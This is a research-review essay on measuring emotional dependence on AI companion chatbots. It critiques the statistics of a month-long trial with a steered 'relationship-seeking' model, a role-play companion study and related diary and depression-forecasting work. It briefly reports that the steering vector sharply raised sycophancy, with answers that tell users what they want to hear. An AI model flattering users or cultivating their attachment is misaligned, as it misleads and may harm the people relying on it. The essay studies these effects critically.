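The researchers steered the model instead of writing "be friendly" in its instructions because users can override written instructions through conversation. In simulated chats where the user asked for a less friendly manner, models relying on written instructions scored about four points lower on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. The steered model's score changed by less than 0.25 points, although this test used settings of ±1.5, stronger than any in the trial. In a preliminary study with 297 people, the perceived warmth of the replies rose steadily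 with the setting, and the replies stayed coherent.

The vector affected sycophancy as well as warmth. On a separate test, the share of sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear, rose from 36.9% at −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. Some effects of a "relationship-seeking" AI may therefore come from flattery.

The researchers also randomly assigned the topic (personal and emotional matters, or debates about UK policy) and whether the AI could remember earlier conversations. The five strengths, two topics and two memory settings made 20 groups of about 100 people each. Memory made little difference to most outcomes.

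### What participants answered, and when

| When | What participants reported |
|---|---|
| Before and after each chat | Mood (emotional topics only) |
| After each chat | How likeable, engaging and helpful the AI was |
| Every Friday | Sadness that the week's chats were over, feeling understood, reliance on the AI, comfort with disclosing personal things |
| Start and end of the month | Depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact, well-being, and intention to seek AI companionship |
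| End only | Whether to say goodbye to the AI, and beliefs about AI consciousness |

Every report was tied to a session or a survey, so the trial never sampled people at ordinary moments away from the AI. But its record of the sessions is unusually complete. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91.2% reached the final day, whereas the MIT and OpenAI trial lost more than half its participants. Dropout did not differ noticeably between the groups.

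### The appeal of a friendly AI

After the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions (+0.5 and +1) 11 points more engaging on a 0–100 scale than the relationship-avoiding ones (−0.5 and −1). By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. A company that chose between them by surveying people after only one chat would have badly overestimated how much those people would prefer the relationship-seeking versions a month later.

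Kirk and colleagues describe this as habituation, but that word fits only half of the change. Ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points out of 100 over the month, while ratings of the cool versions rose by 0.19 a session, or nearly 4 points. People grew slightly bored with the friendly versions and got used to the cool ones. Someone who tired of a friendly AI at the average rate would barely notice the difference.

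Appeal and attachment both peaked at a friendliness setting of around +0.5 and were lower at full strength, perhaps because people are put off when an AI claims to have had a childhood. The researchers also compared 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 with these settings. They placed the typical 2025 model at about +0.27, closer to the most appealing setting than to the neutral one.

Among people discussing emotional topics, the friendly versions left them 2.9 points more positive after a chat than the cool ones did. This benefit faded over the month, as the effect on engagement did.

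### Sadness on the last Friday

The main measure of wanting was one question, asked on four Fridays. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that they felt sad their conversations with the AI were finished that week. Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress. It averaged 6.0 points higher in groups randomly assigned to the friendly versions than in those assigned to the cool ones. It also rose by 1.92 points a week across all conditions, and somewhat faster when the AI was friendlier. Over the same period, ratings of feeling understood by the AI fell by 1.7 points a week.

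A rise of 1.92 points a week sounds like something building up gradually. But the researchers note that the increase came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. The slope of a straight line through four weekly scores $y_1$ to $y_4$ is

$$b = \frac{-1.5\,y_1 - 0.5\,y_2 + 0.5\,y_3 + 1.5\,y_4}{5}$$

Someone who answered 40, 40, 40 and 46.4 would have a slope of exactly 1.92, even though nothing had changed for three weeks.

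The question also meant something different on the last Friday, when the conversations ended for good instead of pausing until Monday. Participants were also losing a paid routine that 93.2% of them said they had enjoyed, so some of the sadness may have been about the study ending. The fact that sadness rose even among people whose AI was cool and formal supports this explanation.

The jump is still useful because distress at separation may only show when a separation is close. In that case, the earlier Friday measurements understated an attachment that was already there. The trial can't distinguish an attachment that grew in the fourth week from one that formed in the first and surfaced in the fourth. Giving some randomly chosen participants a fifth and sixth week would have helped. If their sadness had also risen in week four, the approaching end could not have been the reason.

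Sadness may also not be a measure of wanting. A person can be sad to leave a pleasant holiday job without feeling any urge to go back. Attachment theory treats distress at separation as one of four signs of a bond, according to Harvard's account of research on AI companions. In the addiction theory, wanting is a pull towards the thing itself, which comes in bursts when something brings it to mind. Robinson and Berridge describe cocaine users who kept pressing a button for a dose too weak to feel, while insisting that it delivered nothing. They also doubt that distress at stopping is the core of addiction, because people relapse long after the distress has gone.

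Another Friday question, about whether participants wished they could talk to the AI about problems or decisions between the daily sessions, comes closer to measuring wanting. The researchers averaged the answers with those to a question about whether people had acted on the AI's advice, so the published reliance score combines wanting to talk to the AI with using its advice. People discussing emotional matters scored higher than those debating policy, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth.

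### Choosing to say goodbye

At the end of the trial, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time and earned them nothing. This choice was the trial's only measure of attachment that didn't rely on self-report.

About 44% said goodbye. They had reported much more sadness about the conversations ending than the rest (65.6 on average, against 35.9), so the choice seems to partly reflect feeling. But some people surely said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity. People with friendly versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cool ones, partly because many users of the coldest version did so too. Of the coldest version's users who said goodbye, 15.8% felt more negative towards the AI afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5%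 at the other settings. This is roughly what one would expect if they had been curious about how it would react.

In the single-session study, 28% said goodbye. The odds were therefore about twice as high after a month, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. Both groups came from the same recruitment website. One group had agreed to chat with an AI every weekday for a month, and the other to a single session and a follow-up survey. People who like talking to chatbots were probably more willing to sign up for the month, and those who disliked it could drop out before the goodbye. The difference is large enough that some of it may well come from repeated contact, but how much is unknown.

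The evidence on future intentions is stronger because it comes from random assignment in the longer study. After the month, adjusting for their answers at the start, people who had used a friendly version rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than those who had used a cool one. Emotional conversations raised the rating by 7.4 points relative to political ones. In the single-session study, neither friendliness nor emotional conversation made a significant difference a month later.

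### No benefit after a month

Wanting more of the AI would be less worrying if people wanted it because it was improving their lives, but friendly versions made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues scored these two outcomes by combining questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and well-being. The estimated effect of friendliness was −0.02 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.06) and 0.05 for social health (−0.04 to 0.13). These intervals rule out more than a small average benefit or harm. Everyone in the trial used an AI, so the results do not compare using one with not using one.

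Emotional conversations left people with slightly worse emotional health than political ones did, by 0.09 standard deviations. The researchers interpret this as a missed opportunity, because emotional health was better after political conversations than in the single-session group (0.16), and about the same after emotional ones. That interpretation depends on the non-random comparison with the single-session group. If people who sign up for a month-long study tend to improve anyway, the emotional conversations prevented an improvement they would otherwise have had, which is closer to harm.

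### Four profiles

To see whether wanting and liking diverged in the same people, which averages can't show, the researchers estimated two trends over the month for each participant, one in sadness on Fridays and one in how likeable and engaging the participant found the AI. They then sorted people into four profiles by whether each trend was above or below zero, regardless of its size.

The largest group, 44.8%, wanted and liked the AI more over time. Another 23.4% wanted it more but liked it less, a pattern the researchers describe as showing signals of dependency formation.

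Sorting people by the sign of their trends always produces groups of some size, so finding almost a quarter of ordinary adults in one profile is not alarming by itself. If nobody's feelings had changed and the trends were pure noise, each line would be equally likely to slope up or down, and a quarter of people would land in each profile. The benchmark here is a little different because more than half of participants had rising sadness. The published shares add up to 68.2% of participants with a rising trend in wanting and 42.5% with a falling trend in liking. If the two trends were unrelated, $0.682 \times 0.425$, or 29.0%, of participants would show both.

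| Profile | Observed | Expected if the two trends were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting up, liking up | 44.8% | 39.2% |
| Wanting down, liking down | 19.1% | 13.5% |
| Wanting down, liking up | 12.7% | 18.3% |
| Wanting up, liking down | 23.4% | 29.0% |

The worrying combination was less common than expected by chance. People who came to like the AI more also tended to be sadder about stopping, as happens with most things people enjoy. Some of the 23.4% may still have been becoming dependent, but the size of the group is not evidence that anyone was.

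### How much a trend from four answers can tell

Whether a particular person belongs in the profile depends on how well four answers can measure a trend. Brandmaier, von Oertzen and colleagues (2018), in *Precision, Reliability, and Effect Size of Slope Variance*, discuss a standard formula for this:

$$R = \frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_e^2/\mathrm{SST}}$$

Here $\sigma_S^2$ is how much true trends vary between people, $\sigma_e^2$ is the noise in a single answer, and SST is the sum of the squared distances between each measurement time and the average time. $R$ runs from 0, when differences between the estimated trends are all noise, to 1, when they are all real. With time counted in weeks, SST is $1.5^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 + 1.5^2 = 5$ for ratings on the Fridays of weeks 1 to 4, and 26.6 for 20 daily ratings over the same month.

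Suppose true trends have a standard deviation of 4 points a week and a single answer has 12 points of noise. Both figures are invented, but 12 points is not much on a 100-point slider.

| Schedule | SST | Reliability of one person's trend |
|---|---|---|
| First and last Friday only | 4.5 | 0.33 |
| Four Fridays | 5 | 0.36 |
| Twenty weekdays | 26.6 | 0.75 |

Real data give similar values. In *Adolescent loneliness in the United States*, most participants had four waves of symptom scores. The typical reliability of their individual trends was between 0.21 and 0.37, depending on the scale, while the reliability of their average levels was 0.80 to 0.91. Those waves covered other symptoms over a different timescale, so they are only a rough guide to four Friday answers about sadness. They suggest that four answers can be used to measure whether someone is generally sad to stop much more reliably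 than whether she is getting sadder.

The trial's schedules were therefore good for estimating individual trends in liking but poor for estimating trends in wanting, with reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.36 respectively. If the two trends are normally distributed and unrelated to each other, about four in ten of the people placed in the worrying profile would not belong there. A monitoring system that acted on this classification would raise many false alarms.

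The statistical model introduces a subtler problem. The researchers took each person's trend from a mixed model, which estimates everyone together and pulls uncertain individual trends towards the group average. *Heterogeneity within high-risk trajectories* uses the same kind of estimate as a safeguard, because trends from three measurements are unstable on their own. This is sensible when the goal is to avoid extreme estimates, but it causes trouble when the only thing that counts is the sign. The estimate for one person is roughly

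$$\hat{b}_i = \bar{b} + R\,(b_i - \bar{b})$$

where $b_i$ is the trend in her own answers and $\bar{b}$ is the average trend. If her sadness fell by 2 points a week while the average rose by 1.92, a reliability of 0.36 would give her an estimate of about +0.5. She would count as wanting the AI more, although her own answers went steadily down. The less the data say about individuals, the more of them inherit the direction of the group, and the group's direction came largely from the last Friday.

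### The number needed to harm

Kirk and colleagues also compared how common the worrying profile was in different conditions. They expressed the result as a "number needed to harm", a measure from epidemiology of how many people must be exposed to something for one more to be harmed. If the share affected is $p_1$ among the exposed and $p_0$ among the rest, it is

$$\mathrm{NNH} = \frac{1}{p_1 - p_0}$$

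The figure was 20 for friendly versions compared with cool ones, a difference of 5 percentage points. It was 28 for emotional conversations compared with political ones, and 12 for friendly versions in emotional conversations compared with a cool AI discussing politics.

These comparisons are more informative than the overall 23.4%, because noise should put about the same number of people into the profile in each randomly assigned group. Differences between groups suggest that the AI's manner and the topic affected how many people fit the profile. The evidence for emotional topics alone is weak, though. Its p-value of 0.037 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07.

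The word "harm" also overstates what the researchers counted. They didn't check whether people in this profile slept badly, neglected their friends or struggled to stop. A number needed to harm of 20 could also reflect a slight change in everyone's trends, which would move some people who were near zero into the profile, rather than a severe effect on one person in 20 and none on the other 19. If trends in liking are normally distributed and unrelated to wanting, lowering all of them by about a fifth of a standard deviation would be enough to produce the 5-point difference. The mixed model could add to that difference by pulling people's estimated trends towards their own condition's average, if it gave the friendly conditions a steeper average rise in sadness.

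In a second analysis, the researchers used the size of the gap between each person's two trends instead of the trends' signs. The gap was 0.44 to 0.65 standard deviations larger in the companionship conditions. This is better support for an average effect, but pulling people's estimated trends towards the group average also reduces the spread between them, which makes any difference look larger when measured in standard deviations.

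One difference between participants fits the theory without relying on trends over time. Those with poorer social health at the start found the AI less engaging than others did, yet expressed more interest in AI companionship at the end. They may be the people to monitor, but this finding doesn't show that their interest rose during the trial.

### What two surveys would have missed

If the researchers had questioned people only before the first chat and after the last, they would still have learned that friendliness did not improve mental health but did increase interest in AI companionship. They would have found the 4-point advantage in engagement, but not that it had earlier been 11 points, because nobody can rate an AI before talking to it. They would also have missed the lift in mood, which faded over time.

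For sadness, frequent measurement had less of an advantage. *Optimal two-time point longitudinal models for estimating individual-level change* argues that two measurements can capture a steady trend very well if the questionnaire is reliable and enough time passes between them. The table above partly supports this, since adding two Fridays in the middle raised the reliability of a person's trend only from 0.33 to 0.36. But those Fridays also showed that the change was not steady. With only the first and last Fridays, the researchers would have seen a rise and had no reason to suspect that the approaching end had caused it.

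Daily questions about wanting would have improved both the timing and the reliability. The weekends were a natural time to ask them, because participants went without the AI then. On Saturday evenings, the researchers could have asked participants whether they had thought of talking to it that day and whether they minded that they couldn't. This would have given the researchers three short separations to compare before the final one. They could then have asked the same questions a week after the servers shut down, when anyone who had come to need the AI would have had several days to notice.

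## A 14-day momentary assessment of role-play companion users

Kirk and colleagues asked their last questions on the day participants lost access to the AI. Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Her*, questioned people again a week after they had stopped using a companion. They describe their study as an ecological momentary assessment of people who use role-play companions, chatbots that stay in character as, for example, a fictional hero, a mentor or a lover. The study offers little evidence on whether experience sampling can detect the onset of dependence, mainly because participants reported their mood only while chatting and the researchers did not measure dependence.

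The 102 participants were adults in Australia who had used role-play companions and were not in psychiatric treatment. The researchers couldn't record chats on Character.AI, so they built an imitation. They took 500 popular characters from a directory, then used GPT-5 to write their backstories and GPT-4.1 to write their replies. Participants chose a character and talked to it on days 1 to 7, then spent a week without the platform.

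On each of the seven days, participants rated their mood by picking an emoji when they first logged in, after five minutes of chat, and after ten minutes. They also completed the PHQ-8, an eight-question depression scale, on days 0, 7 and 14.

On day 7, 93 of the 102 participants said the characters were at least as good as they had expected. This is reassuring about the quality of the chats, but the lasting gap in restlessness in Hwang and colleagues' study suggests that even a good imitation differs from a companion someone has confided in for a year.

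The researchers used k-means to group people by their scores for depression, loneliness and social anxiety on day 0. This algorithm places a chosen number of centres among the data and assigns each person to the nearest one.

| Group | People | Scores on day 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 57 | Low on all three |
| Anxiety-dominant | 12 | High social anxiety, moderate loneliness, low depression |
| Mild distress | 10 | High loneliness and social anxiety, moderate depression |
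| Comorbid risk | 23 | High on all three |

Because 44% of participants fell outside the healthy group, Deng and colleagues conclude that vulnerable people are a structural part of the companion-using population. But k-means will produce four groups from any data when set to find four, and a sample of 102 volunteers can't show how common each group is. Two of the groups are very small, which affects nearly every result that follows.

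### A sample with nothing missing

The paper reports 2,142 mood ratings and 306 depression questionnaires from 102 participants. That is exactly 21 ratings per person, or three a day for seven days, and three questionnaires per person, so these figures imply that no participant missed a rating or questionnaire.

The design may explain some of this. The mood question appeared inside a chat the participant was already having, so she didn't have to break off from a lecture or a dinner to answer it. Ordinary phone prompts get much lower response rates. *Young people's compliance with the Experience Sampling Method (ESM)* reports that 1,139 Dutch people aged 12 to 25, who received five prompts a day for three weeks, answered 33.8% of them on average.

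Even so, every participant had to log in and chat for ten minutes on seven days in a row. If each person had a 98% chance of completing any given day, the chance that all 102 people would complete all seven days would be about one in two million.

Most likely, 102 is the number of people who finished, and more began. Deng and colleagues offered a reduced payment to anyone who completed at least six days, so they evidently expected some missing ratings, but the totals can't include a participant with only six days of ratings. Alternatively, 2,142 may be the number of ratings they planned to collect.

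If the analysis includes only participants who finished, the results describe people who were content to talk to a substitute companion every day for a week. Excluding people who left because the chats upset them would make the companion look safer than it was, and excluding those who left because they were bored would make it look more appealing.

### Mood during a chat

To test for changes over time, the researchers used the Mann-Kendall test, which is common in the study of weather and rivers. The test takes a series of values in time order and compares every pair. A pair scores +1 if the later value is higher, −1 if it is lower and 0 if the two are equal. For $n$ values,

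$$S = \sum_{i<j} \operatorname{sgn}(x_j - x_i), \qquad \tau = \frac{S}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $S$ is the total score and $\tau$ runs from −1, when every later value is lower, to +1, when every later value is higher. To judge whether chance could produce the result, the researcher moves $S$ one step towards zero and divides by its standard deviation. If no values are tied and $S$ is positive, this gives

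$$Z = \frac{S-1}{\sqrt{n(n-1)(2n+5)/18}}$$

with $S+1$ on top if $S$ is negative. As PNNL's *Mann-Kendall Test For Monotonic Trend*, a guide from an American government laboratory, explains, a positive $Z$ means that the values tend to rise. The test doesn't require a straight line or a bell-shaped distribution, so it is a reasonable choice for emoji ratings.

Mood generally improved between login and the ten-minute mark. The improvement was largest in the mild-distress group ($\tau$ = 0.278), followed by the healthy group (0.143) and the comorbid group (0.087). In the anxious group it was small and not significant (0.059, p = 0.165). A $\tau$ of 0.143 means that the share of pairs in which the later rating was higher exceeded the share in which it was lower by 14 percentage points, a modest improvement. This is consistent with the relief that De Freitas and colleagues found after 15-minute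 sessions. Nobody in the Australian study spent the ten minutes doing something else for comparison, so the companion may account for only part of the improvement.

The researchers also compared types of character. Mentors and supportive friends raised mood in all four groups, by 0.25 to 0.75 of a point. Romantic companions lowered it by 0.12 of a point in the comorbid group, and Deng and colleagues recommend closer monitoring of people who prefer romantic or antagonistic characters. That drop is weak support for the recommendation because it was small and not significant at the 5% level. Participants also chose their own characters, and people whose mood is already low may be more likely to choose a romantic companion than a mentor.

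### The anxious group's week

The anxious group's decline in mood seems the closest result to an early warning. The researchers averaged the group's mood ratings for each day, giving seven values for the week. The average fell every day from day 1 to day 5 ($\tau$ = −1.00, p = 0.028), and the trend was still downward over days 1 to 6 ($\tau$ = −0.867, p = 0.024). Over the full week, the decline was not significant ($\tau$ = −0.619, p = 0.071) because mood had begun to recover.

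Deng and colleagues emphasise days 1 to 6. But a week contains 15 stretches of three or more consecutive days, which makes 60 across the four groups. Their appendix lists 41 of these, and only two are significant, both in the anxious group and covering nearly the same days. Picking out the most striking of many stretches makes chance findings more likely than the p-values indicate.

Stretches of three or four days can't reach significance. Four values can fall in 24 orders, and only two of those are steady, one rising and one falling, so the smallest exact p-value is 2/24, or 0.083. That leaves six usable stretches per group: three of five days, two of six days and the full week. Seven different values can fall in 5,040 orders, and 380 of them contain at least one stretch that would be significant on this test. A group whose mood varied at random would therefore have a 7.5% chance of showing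 a significant trend. With four such groups, the chance that at least one would show a trend is about 27%.

That calculation assumes that each day's mood is independent of the day before, but moods carry over. Romano and Tirlea proved in *Permutation Testing for Monotone Trend* (2024) that the Mann-Kendall test can give too many false alarms when successive values are correlated, even in very long series, so Deng and colleagues are wrong to describe it as robust to such correlation. If mood is normally distributed and half of any departure from average carries over to the next day, then by Romano and Tirlea's formula a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time would give them about 25% of the time in a long series.

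Both significant stretches remain significant despite the short series. *Analysis of the evolution of agroclimatic risks* (2021), a study of rainfall and farming in Mali, gives eight values as the minimum for the normal approximation behind $Z$, and here there were at most seven. But counting the possible orders directly gives p = 0.017 for both stretches, which is smaller than the published values.

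The anxious group may well have felt worse for a few days, but the evidence is much weaker than p = 0.024 implies. The group average can't show whether all 12 people felt slightly worse or two had a very bad week. With 21 ratings from each person, the researchers could have estimated a separate trend for each participant.

The researchers could also have used only the ratings at login. A daily average combines how someone felt before and after chatting, so a lower average could mean either that she had a worse day or that chatting lifted her mood less.

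The changes in the other groups are even less convincing. The paper describes a mild downturn in the mild-distress group from day 5 to day 7, when the three daily averages fell in sequence (p = 0.296), but three random numbers would be in descending order one time in six.

### Depression scores and the reported rebound

The table gives $\tau$ for each group's depression scores, with the published p-value in brackets. A negative number means that depression fell.

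| Group | Day 0 to day 7 | Day 7 to day 14 | Day 0 to day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | −0.015 (0.804) | +0.041 (0.502) | −0.005 (0.940) |
| Anxiety-dominant | +0.051 (0.744) | −0.029 (0.860) | +0.076 (0.616) |
| Mild distress | −0.432 (0.008) | +0.174 (0.040) | −0.342 (0.036) |
| Comorbid risk | −0.213 (0.037) | +0.078 (0.447) | −0.340 (0.001) |

Deng and colleagues most emphasize the rise in the mild-distress group after day 7, which they call a rebound. It is their main evidence that relief during use is followed by deterioration. The paper reports $Z$ = 1.05 and p = 0.040 for that rise, but a $Z$ of 1.05 corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.29. The appendix repeats both reported numbers and marks the result as significant.

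The mistake must be in the p-value, because $Z$ is consistent with $\tau$. Ten people's scores on two days make 20 values, and with 20 values a $\tau$ of 0.174 gives a $Z$ of about 1.04 before any adjustment for ties. A $Z$ of 2.05 would give p = 0.040, but it would not fit this $\tau$. The study therefore has no significant evidence of a rebound in any group. Several people in the mild-distress group approached or passed 10 points, the usual cut-off for moderate depression, but the group as a whole was still less depressed on day 14 than on day 0.

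The falls in depression also have problems. The $Z$ and $\tau$ values are consistent with a test that combines a group's scores from two days into a single list. For the mild-distress group, that list contains 190 pairs. Ninety of them compare two people on the same day, so whether they count as a rise or a fall depends on the order in which the researchers happened to list the participants. Only ten pairs compare the same person's scores on the two days. Subtracting each person's first score from their second would have been simpler and measured within-person change directly.

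Some fall was also likely whatever participants did. The researchers used the day-0 depression scores to form the groups, so the distressed groups would include some people who were having an unusually bad time that day. If a group's average is $x$, the average for everyone is $m$ and scores on two occasions correlate at $r$, the expected fall on retesting is roughly

$$(1-r)(x-m)$$

Regression to the mean could make depression appear to fall with no real change. For example, if a group started 8 points above the average and repeated scores had a correlation of 0.8 (both figures are invented), its average score would be expected to fall by 1.6 points. The companion is also a doubtful cause because the comorbid group's scores were further below their starting level after the week without the platform than after the week with it.

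There is one more difficulty with using the PHQ-8 here. It normally asks about the past two weeks, whereas this study's phases lasted one week each. Call a person's average symptoms $w_0$ in the week before the study, $w_1$ in the week of chatting and $w_2$ in the week without. If she remembers both weeks equally well, her score is $(w_0 + w_1)/2$ on day 7 and $(w_1 + w_2)/2$ on day 14, up to a constant multiple. The change between the two is

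$$\frac{w_1 + w_2}{2} - \frac{w_0 + w_1}{2} = \frac{w_2 - w_0}{2}$$

The week of chatting cancels out, so a rise after day 7 would mean that the person felt worse without the companion than she had before the study began. It would not show how she felt while using it. People probably give more weight to recent days, so the real scores would fall somewhere between this case and a clean comparison of the weeks with and without the companion. Even a single question about low mood, asked every evening for all 14 days, would have avoided the problem.

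### The hours without a prompt

The researchers asked all 21 mood questions during chats. This event-contingent design let them match users' moods to the words on the screen, but they collected no mood data during the rest of the day, when users might miss the companion or try not to think about it.

Interviews with 16 companion users had given Deng and colleagues good reason to expect that those hours mattered. Two users described effects that an emoji at the ten-minute mark would have missed. One said that after chatting, "I would rather talk to [the character] instead of people," and felt bad on realising it. Another had argued with a harsh character that stayed "in my head" afterwards and made her blunter with real people.

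*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) reports something similar in teenagers' posts about Character.AI, which it examined for signs of addiction. Thirty posts (9.4%) fitted a category that included persistent thoughts about the app and strong urges to return, and an urge to return by definition occurs between sessions.

Sampling only during chats can make growing dependence look like recovery. For example, suppose a user's mood is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. At first she opens the app only when her mood is 3 or lower, so her average mood at login is 2. Later she opens it whenever her mood is 5 or lower, and the average rises to 3. She feels no better overall, but she now turns to the companion for milder troubles. A few prompts at random times would show that her general mood hadn't changed.

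This distortion was probably small in the Australian study, since everyone had to log in daily. But because participants were paid to open the app every day, their daily logins weren't evidence that they wanted to use it.

The second week, without the platform, was the best opportunity to observe distress at separation, but the researchers questioned participants only once, at the end. With two random prompts a day, they could have asked whether participants missed the character or had turned to somebody else. They would also have learned whether participants had gone back to their own companions on Character.AI or Replika, in which case the week was hardly a separation.

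The chat logs could not fill these gaps. The researchers ran all 17,305 exchanges through OpenAI's moderation software, which looks for harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, not dependence. They then checked the flagged exchanges by hand. In the healthy group, 24.1% of exchanges contained such material, compared with 6.0% to 11.2% in the other groups. Most of it was violence or harassment, often as part of a story, and one example of harassment was a remark about "fat cats". An alarm that counted flagged messages would have gone off most often for the people with the fewest symptoms. Deng and colleagues reasonably argue against using such counts to measure a user's risk.

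### Diaries about emotional support

Written diaries can record why someone turned to an AI, which an emoji can't. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied how people come to trust the AI they use for emotional support. The 24 participants already used general-purpose AI this way at least once a week. For two weeks, they filled in a 12-question form after each such conversation and could attach the transcript. They were then interviewed. All 24 mentioned convenience, and one wrote that "it's there whenever I'm in trouble".

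A remark like that could come from someone who finds the AI useful or from someone who can no longer cope alone. A long enough diary can help distinguish the two, but these diaries were short. Participants wrote 92 entries, just under four each on average, and the minimum was three. Many presumably had other conversations they didn't record, and a gap between entries could mean either that they didn't need the AI or that they didn't want to fill in another form.

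Xu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, followed 26 students for four weeks as they tried two mental health apps, Woebot and Wysa, for two weeks each. The students saved screenshots and notes at emotional moments and discussed them in weekly interviews. Eighteen reported at least a slight bond with one of the chatbots, including students with high well-being and students with low well-being, so looking for attachment only in people who are already distressed would miss some cases. Both apps relied mainly on scripted replies at the time, so the findings may not apply to companions that can talk about anything.

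Trylińska-Tekielska, Fijałkowski and colleagues (2026) also used diaries in a smaller study, *A pilot study of human–AI conversational interaction*, which let 19 psychology students choose between a chatbot and a psychologist. Because the sample was so small and participants picked their own group, the results can help form questions for a larger study but can't show how the two kinds of support compare.

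### Four sessions a day with a support companion

The study closest in design to the Australian one sampled people more often. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave American adults a companion called PAIR for 14 days. PAIR asks about an event, acknowledges the user's feelings and then suggests something to do. Nineteen of the 24 people recruited finished, completing 1,093 sessions, or about four a day each. Participants had a check-in each morning and a reflection each evening, and could start a session whenever something happened. These unscheduled sessions made up 55% of the total.

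Participants rated how pleasant, activated and in control they felt before and after each session. Pleasantness rose by an average of 0.53 points on a nine-point scale. It rose by 1.34 in sessions that began at 4 or below and fell by 0.11 in those that began at 7 or above. Regression to the mean would produce some of this pattern. Quan and colleagues averaged the changes within each person before testing them, so their overall result doesn't have the problem of the pooled lists in the Australian analysis.

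The number of sessions a day hardly changed, but the length of participants' messages fell by about 4.3% a day, or roughly 43% between the first day and the last. Over the same period, their ratings of how helpful the sessions were rose slightly. As in the two-week Replika trial, someone who looked only at the log would have thought participants were losing interest. In interviews, some explained that they had learned how the companion worked. One deliberately kept her opening short because she knew the companion would ask follow-up questions.

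PAIR's morning and evening sessions measured mood more regularly than prompts that appear only when someone chooses to chat. But each one led straight into a conversation with the companion, so this study also has no record of how people felt when they were not using it. It did not measure dependence either. The unscheduled sessions could have shown whether anyone began to open PAIR more often or in milder moods, but the published analysis reports the trend for all sessions together.

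No finished or registered study appears to have prompted companion users at random moments outside the chat to ask whether they were becoming dependent on their companion. Zhao and colleagues came closest by surveying ChatGPT users daily during two weeks without AI assistants, but most had been using it to get work done.

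## Whether dense sampling can predict onset: evidence from depression

Psychiatric researchers have spent about a decade trying to predict episodes of depression and mania with experience sampling. Participants answered up to ten prompts a day, often for months, and some fell ill during the study. These studies are the closest available test of whether dense sampling can detect the onset of dependence on an AI companion. However, they concern different conditions, and most participants had been ill before, so the studies mostly tested whether sampling can predict the return of an illness rather than its first appearance.

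Researchers first tested whether people's moods become unstable in a characteristic way before a depressive episode, and the results have mostly been disappointing. A simpler method, which checks whether someone has moved away from her own usual level, has done better.

### Why recovery might slow before a tipping point

The idea that dense sampling could predict the onset of depression comes from research on systems that change abruptly. *Building an Early Warning System for Depression*, the plan for a large Dutch study, gives the example of lakes that turn from clear to murky. Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues (2024), in *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology*, explain the theory with a ball resting in a basin. An upset pushes the ball up the side, and it rolls back. If the basin becomes shallower, the same push moves the ball further and it takes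 longer to return. Eventually a slight push sends it into a neighbouring basin, which could represent depression, and it stays there. Researchers call the increasingly slow recovery "critical slowing down" and its statistical traces "early-warning signals".

Write $d_t$ for the departure of someone's mood from its usual level at prompt $t$. A simple model of recovery is

$$d_{t+1} = \varphi\, d_t + e_{t+1}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(d) = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{1-\varphi^2}$$

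where $e_{t+1}$ is the effect of new events, $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of those effects, and $\varphi$ is the share of a departure that survives until the next prompt. In this model $\varphi$ is also the autocorrelation, the correlation between each report and the next.

If $\varphi$ is 0.2, less than 1% of a departure remains after three prompts, and the variance of mood is 1.04 times $\sigma_e^2$. If $\varphi$ is 0.9, 73% remains after three prompts and the variance is 5.3 times $\sigma_e^2$, because upsets of the same size last longer and their effects accumulate. Autocorrelation and variance should therefore both rise as a tipping point approaches, even if average mood stays the same. The theory is attractive because these rises could give warning before symptoms get worse.

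In an invented example, a woman rates how low she feels from 0 to 10 on eight evenings in March and eight in May.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| May | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2.25 | 0.61 |

The autocorrelation here is

$$r = \frac{d_1 d_2 + d_2 d_3 + \dots + d_7 d_8}{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_8^2}$$

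For May, the departures from the mean are 0, 2, 2, 1, −1, −2, −2 and 0, so $r = 11/18$. The monthly average is the same in March and May, but a bad evening in March was over by the next day, while a bad spell in May lasted three evenings. Eight ratings are far too few for a reliable estimate, so researchers usually calculate both figures over a window of two to four weeks, moved forward one report at a time.

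### One man's relapse

The early evidence came from comparisons between people. *Critical slowing down as early warning for the onset* (2014) reported that variance and autocorrelation were higher in people whose depressive symptoms were about to change. The difference could arise because some people always have more volatile moods and are also more prone to depression. To test whether variance and autocorrelation give early warning, researchers need to check whether they rise within one person before an episode.

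Wichers and Groot (2016) reported the first such case in *Critical slowing down as a personalized early warning signal for depression*. A 57-year-old man with a history of repeated depression reduced his dose of the antidepressant venlafaxine from 150 mg to zero over eight weeks. Neither he nor the researchers knew in advance when the reduction would begin. He answered up to ten prompts a day and completed 1,474 reports over 239 days, as well as weekly depression scores.

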